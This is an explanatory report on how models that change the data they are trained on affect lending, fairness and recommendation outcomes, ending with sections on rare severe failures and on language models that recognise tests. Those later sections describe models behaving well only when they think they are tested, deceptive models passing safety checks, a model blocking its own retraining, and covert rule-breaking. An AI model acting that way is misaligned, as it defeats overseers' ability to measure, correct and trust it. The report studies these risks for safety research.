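Suppose 70% of applicants with a good credit history repay, and 30% of those with a bad one. The lender then starts offering lower interest rates to applicants with a higher predicted chance of repaying, which makes their loans easier to repay. Say a group's repayment rate rises above its original level by 1 percentage point for every 4 points the prediction is above 50%, and falls in the same way when the prediction is below 50%. If the model predicts 70% for good histories, 75% repay. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 75%, and 76.25% repay. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the actual repayment rate both settle at about 76.7%.

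This is a version of a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, who measure loss as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The table shows the figures for good histories, and those for bad histories mirror them.

| Model | Predicted | Repay | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

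A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. The optimal model here is wrong by ten percentage points but has the lowest loss, because extreme predictions push outcomes towards the extremes and make them easier to predict. It predicts that 10% of applicants with bad histories will repay. Using it lowers the lender's loss, but the share of these applicants who repay falls from 30% at the start to 20%.

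*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) finds the same tendency in a simple setting with yes-or-no outcomes. When outcomes follow predictions, the model with the lowest loss on the data it gives rise to is biased towards extreme values and shifts outcomes towards them. Accounting for the model's effects therefore doesn't remove the need to constrain them.

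Stable models are also easier to find. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can check stability by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes. To check that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that deploying it would produce.

### When retraining settles down

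Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

- The gradient of the loss changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- When θ changes by one unit, D(θ) moves by at most α in Wasserstein distance.

One round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most α·β/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. In the interest-rate example, each round closes three-quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model. If the loss also changes by at most L_z per unit change in the data, every stable model lies within 2·L_z·α/γ of every optimal one, so the distinction matters little when the public reacts weakly.

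Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is not met. A navigation app that predicts congestion on a road, on a scale from 0 to 1, illustrates one counterexample. If the prediction is below one half, every driver takes the road and congestion is 1. Otherwise everyone avoids it and congestion is 0. With each retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists.

Neural networks rarely have strongly convex losses, and a developer seldom knows α before deployment. When the model is retrained on samples, the number of fresh records that the proof requires in each round grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem also concerns only the loss.

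With a limit on V, the matching procedure is repeated constrained minimisation, in which the lender solves the same constrained problem on each new batch of data as if the distribution would now stay fixed. If the procedure settles on a model θ*, then θ* meets the limit on the data it produces, so V(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ ε holds apart from sampling error. This is the guarantee the lender originally wanted, but it does not cover the rounds before the model settles, and the lender may not like the resulting population.

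### Learning from people who react

A developer often tries a model on a few people before releasing it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what the developer can learn from such a trial when people both inside and outside the sample react to the predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts and everybody else does the opposite, so the developer retrains on data that merely repeats the model's own predictions.

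Rodemann and colleagues bound the error outside the sample, assuming only that people's reactions change continuously with the model. One of their examples is a route-planning app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The company can count the test users who changed route because of a prediction, and the bound depends on this response rate. The guarantee loosens as the model influences more people, so a developer faces a trade-off between changing the population and learning about it. Rodemann and colleagues also prove that retraining on the altered sample can improve the guarantee.

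The paper illustrates the theory with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. Job centres predict who will stay unemployed and offer training to those at high risk. Suppose 60% of some group would stay unemployed without training and 40% with it. After a year of training, the records show 40%. If the model is retrained on these records without data on who received training, it might rate the group as low risk, and the job centre would withdraw the training that had lowered the figure.

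### A lending market with a memory

In the basic theory, people respond to each model as if it were the first, but real loan applicants carry their savings and debts from one year to the next. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) therefore models a lending market in which each group's qualification rate π, the share of its members who would repay, depends on its previous value. Raab gives the details in his dissertation.

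People choose in each round whether to become qualified. They look at others in their own group and tend to copy whatever paid well. The payoffs in the main simulation are:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unqualified | 5.5 | 0.1 |

The average payoffs of being qualified (Q) and unqualified (N) depend on the lender's true and false positive rates:

Q = 1.0 · TPR + 0.5 · (1 − TPR)

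N = 5.5 · FPR + 0.1 · (1 − FPR)

The replicator equation, which biologists and economists use to describe how successful strategies spread, gives the next qualification rate:

new π = π · Q / (π · Q + (1 − π) · N)

In other words, the odds of being qualified, π/(1 − π), multiply by Q/N in each round.

If the qualification rate starts at 0.5, a lenient threshold with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 gives Q = 0.90 and N = 1.18, so the qualification rate falls to 0.45/1.04 = 0.43. From the same starting point, a strict threshold with rates of 0.7 and 0.1 gives Q = 0.85 and N = 0.64, so the qualification rate rises to 0.57. The strict threshold rejects more applicants who can repay, which lowers Q slightly, but it also halves the chance that an applicant who can't repay collects 5.5.

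### How equal approval rates can widen the gap

In each round, the lender in the model uses current data to pick the most profitable cut-off for each group, subject to its fairness constraint. Credit scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people. The groups differ only in how many of their members are qualified.

Suppose two groups of equal size start with qualification rates of 60% and 30%. With these scores and the payoffs that Raab uses for borrowers and lender, one round gives:

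| Constraint | Qualified people approved (a, b) | New rate, group a | New rate, group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91%, 75% | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Equalised odds | 84%, 84% | 59% | 29% | 30 points |
| Demographic parity | 75%, 93% | 69% | 20% | 49 points |

Under demographic parity the lender approves about 49% of each group. To reach that figure in group b, it has to approve 30% of the unqualified members, so unqualified members gain 1.70 on average and qualified members only 0.96. In group a it approves 9% of the unqualified members, and qualified members gain more. The constraint was meant to offset the gap in qualifications between the groups, but it gives members of each group a reason to preserve or widen that gap. In the next round group b is even less qualified, so the lender has to lower its cut-off further. Raab's simulations end with nearly everyone qualified in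 one group and nearly no one in the other.

The lender would not notice this by measuring V, because it restores equal approval rates in every round. It would also have to track the qualification rates.

Equalised odds has a milder effect. Both groups face the same TPR and FPR, so their odds of being qualified change by the same factor. The odds in group a therefore always remain 3.5 times those in group b, as they were at the start.

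Without a constraint, both groups settle at a qualification rate of about 43%. But the lender reaches this result by setting a stricter cut-off for group b and rejecting a quarter of its qualified members, compared with 9% in group a. The simulation shows that a fairness constraint can do long-term damage, but the policy that avoids the damage uses separate cut-offs, which the law often forbids where the groups are races or sexes.

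### What the backfire depends on

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 5.5 for unqualified people who get a loan. With the lenient threshold above, the qualification rate falls only if that payoff exceeds 4.1. If it were 1.0, the same as for qualified borrowers, people would be better off qualified at any threshold. Both groups would then move towards full qualification, even under demographic parity. Default usually does lasting harm, such as damaging a borrower's credit record, so 5.5 seems high for ordinary loans.

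The model also needs closed groups, in which people copy successful strategies only from their own group. If they copied from the whole population, both groups would have the same qualification rate after one round, whatever the lender did. Raab acknowledges that race or sex may not mark out closed groups, and he defines a group by how little information it exchanges with others. Real groups are presumably neither completely isolated nor completely mixed. Borrowers' behaviour is simulated throughout, so the model shows that the backfire can happen, but not how often it does.

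### Constraints that help and constraints that harm

A loan can also change a borrower's prospects directly. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study a single round of lending and conclude that common fairness criteria do not, in general, promote improvement over time. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes their model and adds that demographic parity and equal opportunity can sometimes cause a greater decline than an unconstrained policy.

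Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then helps the borrower, on average, only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Suppose also that a group of 100 applicants has 20 people at each of five chances of repaying: 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The lender makes a profit only on the 20 most likely to repay, so it approves 20% of the group unless demographic parity requires it to match another group's higher approval rate.

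| Approval rate | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (no constraint) | +7.0 |
| 40% | +9.5 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −8.0 |

A constraint that raises the approval rate to 40% helps the group. At 60% the group gains less than it would have without the constraint, and at 80% it ends up worse off than before. The same definition of fairness can produce any of these results, depending on how the other group is doing.

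Liu and colleagues also found that measurement error makes fairness criteria work well in more situations. For instance, if the lender's records understate how reliably the group repays, an unconstrained lender approves too few of its members, and a fairness constraint leads the lender to approve more people whom a loan would help.

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) reports that, over many rounds, fixed fairness constraints sometimes reinforce a disparity, and that even where they could help, the result is very sensitive to the details of the problem. It suggests two other interventions. The first is for a lender that must satisfy a constraint in every round to choose a fair policy that is not the most profitable one, which can sometimes raise qualification in the long run. The second is for society to make it easier for people to become or stay qualified, which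 always raises the long-run qualification rate in that model. In a simple case where 20% of unqualified people become qualified each year and 10% of qualified people lose their qualification, the rate settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. Raising the 20% to 30% increases the long-run rate to 75%.

Some proposals apply a constraint at only one stage. *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2020) describes Hu and Chen's model of a labour market with temporary and permanent employers. Temporary employers must hire from disadvantaged groups, while permanent employers choose freely. The constraint is meant to reduce discrimination by bringing those workers into the temporary market.

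### Three ways to plan for the reaction

Raab's dissertation develops three methods that drop the assumption of a fixed distribution. They ask for different knowledge and promise different things:

| Method | What the developer must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained projected gradient | How loss and V respond to a small change in the model, after people react | Convergence to a local optimum that meets the limit |
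| Feedback control | Each group's true qualification rate | Equal qualification rates in the long run, within the lending model |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | A description of the situation in which its dynamics are linear | With high probability, total shortfalls that grow more slowly than the number of trials |

A developer can also use these methods to set limits that ordinary constrained training cannot impose, such as equal qualification rates. With this limit, V depends only on the data, so no choice of θ changes it if the data stay fixed.

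### Constrained projected gradient

The first method applies when the data depend only on the current model. Raab's example is a recommendation service whose users leave when the recommendations get worse. In one of his illustrations, the service can give two groups recommendations of any quality, q₁ and q₂, as long as q₁² + q₂² is at most 1. About half of a group uses the service at a quality of 0.62, and the share rises steeply with quality around that point.

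Suppose the company starts with a small imbalance and keeps retraining for its current users:

| Round | Quality for each group | Share using the service | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75, 0.66 | 93%, 70% | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.60 | 97%, 40% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.93, 0.38 | almost 100%, 1% | 0.93 |

The total value is the sum of each group's quality multiplied by the share of its users who remain. Each update would have improved this total if nobody had left. Instead, the company loses nearly all of the second group. A quality of 0.71 for both groups would have kept 85% of each and produced a total value of 1.20.

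Constrained projected gradient replaces retraining with small steps:

1. Estimate how the loss and V would change with each parameter, including the effect of people's reactions.
2. If V is above its limit, consider only steps that should remove at least a fixed fraction of the excess. If V is below its limit, allow it to use up at most that fraction of the slack.
3. Among the permitted steps, take the one that best reduces the loss, with a penalty for large steps.

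The company gets the estimates from small trials, in which it shows slightly different models to random subsets of users and compares what the users do. Raab proves that the method converges to a local optimum that meets the limit if the steps are small enough, every step has a permitted option, and V has no local minimum other than its global minimum.

The experiments used Alabama census records and a collection of film ratings, with an invented formula for how many users leave. The constraint limited the difference in participation between groups. Raab compared constrained projected gradient with ordinary retraining and with an unconstrained version that accounted for users' reactions. Only constrained projected gradient met the limit and reached a local optimum in every experiment. In the main income task, ordinary retraining ended with the largest disparity, and the unconstrained version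 stopped at an unfair local optimum. In the film task, where the aim was equal participation by men and women, neither alternative met the limit. In a task with three income groups, constrained projected gradient temporarily increased the disparity, which Raab attributes to a large first step.

He chose the starting points and settings to show a range of outcomes, so the experiments don't measure how often the alternatives fail. The trials are also a practical weakness because some reactions are slow. Users can leave a website within days, but borrowers may take years to change their finances. If people in different trial groups talk to each other, everyone responds to a mixture of the models, and comparing the groups understates the reaction.

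### Feedback control

The second method is for the lending market. The lender starts with the shared cut-off c that equalised odds requires, then shifts it slightly for each group in proportion to the gap in qualification rates:

cut-off for a = c − k · (π_a − π_b) / (2 · π_a · (1 − π_a))

cut-off for b = c + k · (π_a − π_b) / (2 · π_b · (1 − π_b))

Raab uses k = 0.1. His printed formula has the two signs reversed, but he describes the shift as a move towards the unconstrained lender's cut-offs, which requires the signs given here. In the example with rates of 60% and 30%, the gap narrows to 26 points after one round with these signs and widens to 33 with the printed ones.

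The correction shrinks as the gap closes, and the lender returns to a single cut-off. Until then, the lender treats the groups slightly differently. In the first round, it approves 86% of the qualified members of group a and 83% of those in group b. The gap would halve in about five rounds. If a round is the time it takes people to see how others' loans turned out, five rounds could take many years.

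Raab notes that the lender doesn't need to know the payoffs in detail, but it does need to know which way people respond. The correction works because, under these payoffs, a stricter cut-off encourages people to become qualified. If easier credit encouraged them instead, the same correction would widen the gap. The lender also has to measure true qualification rates, so it again needs to lend to some applicants whom the model would refuse.

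### Learning the dynamics through deployment

If the developer doesn't know how people will respond, it can try to learn this while the model is in use. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) treat the problem as constrained reinforcement learning, where the current distribution is the state and choosing θ is the action. The developer tries to minimise the loss summed over H rounds while keeping the summed violation within a limit. It may therefore accept a larger violation now if that leads to a better population later.

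Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, keeps running estimates of the long-term loss and violation of each choice, and gives untested choices the benefit of the doubt so that it explores them. It groups H rounds into an episode. After K episodes, with high probability, both the total loss above the optimum and the total excess over the limit are at most proportional to

H² · √(d³ · K)

apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features that describe the state and the model. Dividing by K gives an average per episode that shrinks as 1/√K. The proof assumes that some policy meets the limit with room to spare, and that the developer already has features in which the dynamics, loss and violation are all linear.

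The guarantee is weak in practice. With ten rounds per episode and ten features, the bound falls below the worst possible result only after 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. No lender could run that many decade-long episodes, and the early ones affect real applicants.

Yin and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. They combined census data with the simulated lending market and compared L-UCBFair, R-TD3 and retraining under a penalty for unequal approval rates. R-TD3 is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that gradually shifts weight from the loss to the constraint violation, with no guarantee for the constraint. Retraining drove the two groups' qualification rates apart. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 raised the rates, brought them closer together and had a lower total loss, but they did so by allowing more inequality along the way. On Raab's plots, violations of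 demographic parity reach 0.07 with retraining, 0.17 with L-UCBFair and 0.81 with R-TD3. A lender that must answer to a regulator every year could hardly use R-TD3, even if its applicants would eventually be better off.

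## Handling rare severe violations and models that recognise tests

Constraining an average is reasonable when violations can be corrected later, as when a lender finds unequal approval rates one year and corrects them the next. Some violations are too severe to handle this way. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses. A test of 2,000 prompts has a 99.8% chance of finding no such answer, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand of them.

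Counting severe violations more heavily in V doesn't help much. If a dangerous answer counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary violation, dangerous answers add 0.01 to the true V. But 998 of every 1,000 test sets of this size contain no dangerous answer, so the measured V usually misses that 0.01. Limits on the tail of the cost distribution have the same weakness.

### How many trials a rare event needs

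If violations occur independently at rate p, the chance that n trials contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, a developer needs n large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(20) / 0.000001 ≈ 3 million

All three million trials must come from the target distribution T and finish without a violation. One violation raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials, and two raise it to 6.3 million. Even a model that passes could commit nearly a thousand violations in a billion uses.

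Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, asks a stricter question in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). If a model has behaved acceptably in n training steps, how likely is it to misbehave at least once in m deployment steps? He assumes that the steps are independent, that the distribution stays fixed and that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. The probability is then

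m / (m + n + 1)

After three million clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next billion uses is 99.7%. The developer can be 99% sure of no failures for only about the next 30,000 uses. Hubinger calls the assumption about failure rates behind these figures conservative, since developers may have reason to expect severe failures to be rare.

The risk of disaster is much smaller if the system can survive a failure. Hubinger estimates that if one failure has probability ε, the probability of d failures is roughly ε^d. By this estimate, a 10% risk falls to about 1% if disaster requires two failures.

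### Training for acceptable behaviour

Hubinger builds on a proposal by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that separates acceptable behaviour from good performance. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable. The standard is low because the model has to meet it every time. Christiano hopes that this requirement will not make a hard task much harder, and that a model which is always acceptable and performs well on average will be good enough.

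A developer could add a term for unacceptable behaviour to the training loss. Hubinger expects most safe systems to include something like this, but says it gives only an average-case guarantee, and only without distribution shift. He also warns that a model capable of planning may pursue an objective that differs from its training loss. Such a model could behave well in training because it has learned that it is in training, in which case a low loss would be poor evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

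Another approach is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developer trains the model on them. But nobody can write out every future situation in full. Hubinger's version therefore relaxes the search:

1. An adversary describes a kind of situation in which the model might behave unacceptably, without having to produce a complete input.
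2. An overseer, such as a person assisted by the model and by tools for inspecting it, estimates how likely that situation is in deployment and how likely the model is to misbehave in it.
3. Training penalises the model by the product of the two probabilities.

Suppose a situation arises once in 100,000 uses and the model would misbehave in half of those cases, so the penalty is five in a million. Ordinary testing would need about 600,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once, but the overseer might find it by inspecting the model.

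The method allows T to differ from the source distribution S, but it needs a forecast of T. If the overseer thinks a situation is 1,000 times rarer than it is, the penalty is 1,000 times too small. The method also needs very good inspection tools, and Hubinger concludes that it has little chance of working without them. He also concludes that the hardest requirement is that a competitive model exists whose acceptability an overseer can verify. His post is a theoretical analysis and reports no trial of the full method.

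A reader objected that training on the acceptability check could teach the model only to pass the check, which would make bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He replied that the check only has to work before a model becomes deceptive, so the danger is ordinary overfitting, not a model trying to defeat the check. He hoped to check for a simpler property that rules out deception. His reply depends on the check detecting the problem early enough, which no one can confirm from the check's own scores. Developers could keep a second check out of training, as they do with held-out data, but it would lose its value if they repeatedly chose models that passed it.

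### When retraining is enough

Christiano considers ordinary distribution shift manageable because a developer can retrain the model whenever the data change. He argues that the total error of neural networks over time seems to exceed that of the best model they could have learned by only a bounded amount. If each shift causes 200 extra mistakes before retraining catches up, ten shifts cause 2,000, even if the model is used billions of times in between. Retraining works less well when the model's own decisions keep changing the data.

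He makes an exception for failures that prevent further correction. If a model's first serious mistake on new data is to stop its developers from retraining it, a bound on total error offers no protection. Hubinger agrees that continuous retraining does not remove this problem, because a deployed system may be able to take irreversible actions. Retraining may still increase the number of failures needed for a disaster, which is the d in his estimate.

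Christiano hopes that developers can train a model to keep a wide margin from irreversible harm while performing its main task almost as well. The model could be very cautious about such actions without matching human judgement in every detail. One critic replied that caution can't be separated from detailed judgement in large tasks, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war. A system can withstand a few random errors among thousands of small decisions, but if the model misunderstands the situation, many decisions will go wrong together. The hope is therefore more plausible for a model with a narrow task and few powers.

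### A limit on every input

*Everywhere Learning* studies pointwise constraints, which must hold on every input, and formulates the problem as

minimise L(θ, D) over θ, subject to v(θ, z) ≤ c for almost every z in D

where v measures the violation on one input z, and c is the limit. Each input has its own Lagrange multiplier λ(z). In training, this means one multiplier per record. A multiplier is large when the limit on an input strongly affects the solution but the input is rare.

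Rare inputs can make learning very slow. In the paper's example, the loss is (θ − 1)², and θ must not exceed x, a random number between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the correct answer is θ = 0. A developer who has only a sample will set θ to the smallest x in it, so θ can exceed the limit by up to that amount. The table compares uniformly distributed values with the distribution F(x) = e^(1 − 1/x), under which values near 0 are extremely rare. Each entry is the value below which one record in the sample is expected to fall.

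| Records | Uniform distribution | Values near 0 extremely rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000001 | 0.05 |

In both columns, about one new input in a million violates the limit after training on a million records. But in the second column, training on a million times as many records reduces the worst violation by less than two-thirds. For other distributions, the worst violation shrinks even more slowly, so no single rate of learning holds for all distributions.

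The paper's remedy is to cap the multipliers, which permits violations on a few inputs for a fixed penalty. This makes learning more reliable, but the limit is no longer strict. In one experiment, a model predicted whether a group of cooperating AI agents would solve a coding problem. The training data contained far fewer problems from HumanEval than from MBPP. Compared with ordinary training, the capped method improved accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%. The average loss on MBPP rose by 41.1%, mostly without changing which predictions were correct.

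In this method, "everywhere" covers only the kinds of input that have positive probability in S, so the constraint doesn't apply to other kinds, even if they are common in T. Training on a sample also doesn't ensure that the limit holds on all of S. The theorem guarantees it for all but a small share of inputs. If that share shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size, reducing it to one in a million would take around a trillion records.

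*Learning Samples Importance* (Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces the separate multipliers with a function that also gives a multiplier for a new input. A developer could use this function to find new examples on which the limit matters most. The paper's guarantees still assume that new inputs come from the same distribution.

### Why recognising a test defeats it

Suppose a model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. If q is the share of real inputs that it mistakes for tests, then

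V(θ, T) = q · V_test + (1 − q) · V_real

If a model's violation rate is 0.1% when it thinks it is being tested (V_test) and 6% otherwise, and it mistakes 5% of deployment cases for tests (q = 5%), its violation rate in deployment is 5.7%. If it also recognises every test case, the rate measured on held-out data is 0.1%, however large the sample. Training under a constraint on the same kind of data also directly constrains only V_test.

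Whether an input looks like a test is a feature that the model responds to, and its distribution shifts between testing and deployment. Reweighting old records can't correct this shift, because every record in S looks like a test. A worst-case bound over nearby distributions doesn't help either, because the two distributions are too far apart. If every test input looks like a test and only 5% of real inputs do, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.95.

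A model may recognise every test and still behave identically in deployment, in which case V_test equals V_real and the test is valid. Developers therefore have to measure recognition and its effect on behaviour separately. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls it a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks that test behaviour is a proxy for deployment behaviour.

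### Evidence that models recognise tests

Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which nine leading models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where a model acts as an agent. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six open models also separated test prompts from deployment prompts, with a score above 0.7.

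Neither result shows that a model thinks about testing while it answers. Researchers often search a model's written reasoning for mentions of testing, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. Researchers have found cases where this model adds the hints without saying that it has recognised a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares stated awareness of testing in safety tests and in deployment, and warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

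### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published experiments on training models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions in such evaluations, and removing this reasoning can increase them. Because the researchers intervened on the reasoning, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that some of the good behaviour depended on the model treating the tests as tests.

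Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when its researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress stated awareness of testing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that many of the internal features involved had become more prominent during alignment training. One of them represented fake or suspicious content. Suppressing such a feature may change more than awareness of testing, so the result doesn't give the exact violation rate in real use.

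Correlations are harder to interpret. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), the model QwQ-32B had an execution rate of 16% when it showed awareness of a test and 39% when it did not. But hypothetical scenarios made up 57% of the first set and 39% of the second, so the type of scenario may explain part of the difference.

Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. This gap is the difference in a model's willingness to comply when it believes it is being observed and when it does not. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who inserted statements about testing into the reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, and found that the answers changed only slightly. Their experiments did not cover closed models or awareness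 that models did not state.

These findings are compatible because the effect can vary with the model and the behaviour under test. Whether an effect counts as small also depends on the limit. A difference of one percentage point between test and deployment would matter little to a lender with a tolerance of five points, but it is 10,000 times a limit of one in a million.

### Testing on real conversations

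Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response, had a new model write a replacement, and graded the replacements for misbehaviour. To measure test recognition, they asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, and used monitors to check the original model's reasoning.

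| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning states awareness of an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The first figure was between 98.9% and 100% across all the traditional tests, including ordinary coding and mathematics. The classifier often relied on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. The simulated conversations begin with real ones, so they avoid most of these clues.

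The simulation also produces a forecast of V. Williams and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and compared them with the rates after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over several releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. A developer who relied on this forecast and set a limit of 5 per 100,000 would have approved a model whose actual rate was seven times the limit.

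Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most, which are also where a developer most needs a warning.

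Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because a new model may edit files or contact services. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. When this second model had access to the original records, code and services, a classifier picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The method uses recent deployment data in place of S, so it still assumes that users of the next model will behave like users of the last one. It also can't measure rare events. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million conversations.

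Developers therefore still need artificial scenarios for rare, severe failures, and these are the hardest to pass off as real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes signs of a test in the software environment from signs in the task itself. Developers can make the environment more realistic, but many severe risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

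Hubinger suggests another use for inspection tools. If developers could use them to find out which differences between training and deployment a model can detect, they could deploy it only where it detects none. That would restore the average-case guarantee, but developers would still need three million trials without a violation to show by testing that the violation rate is below one in a million.
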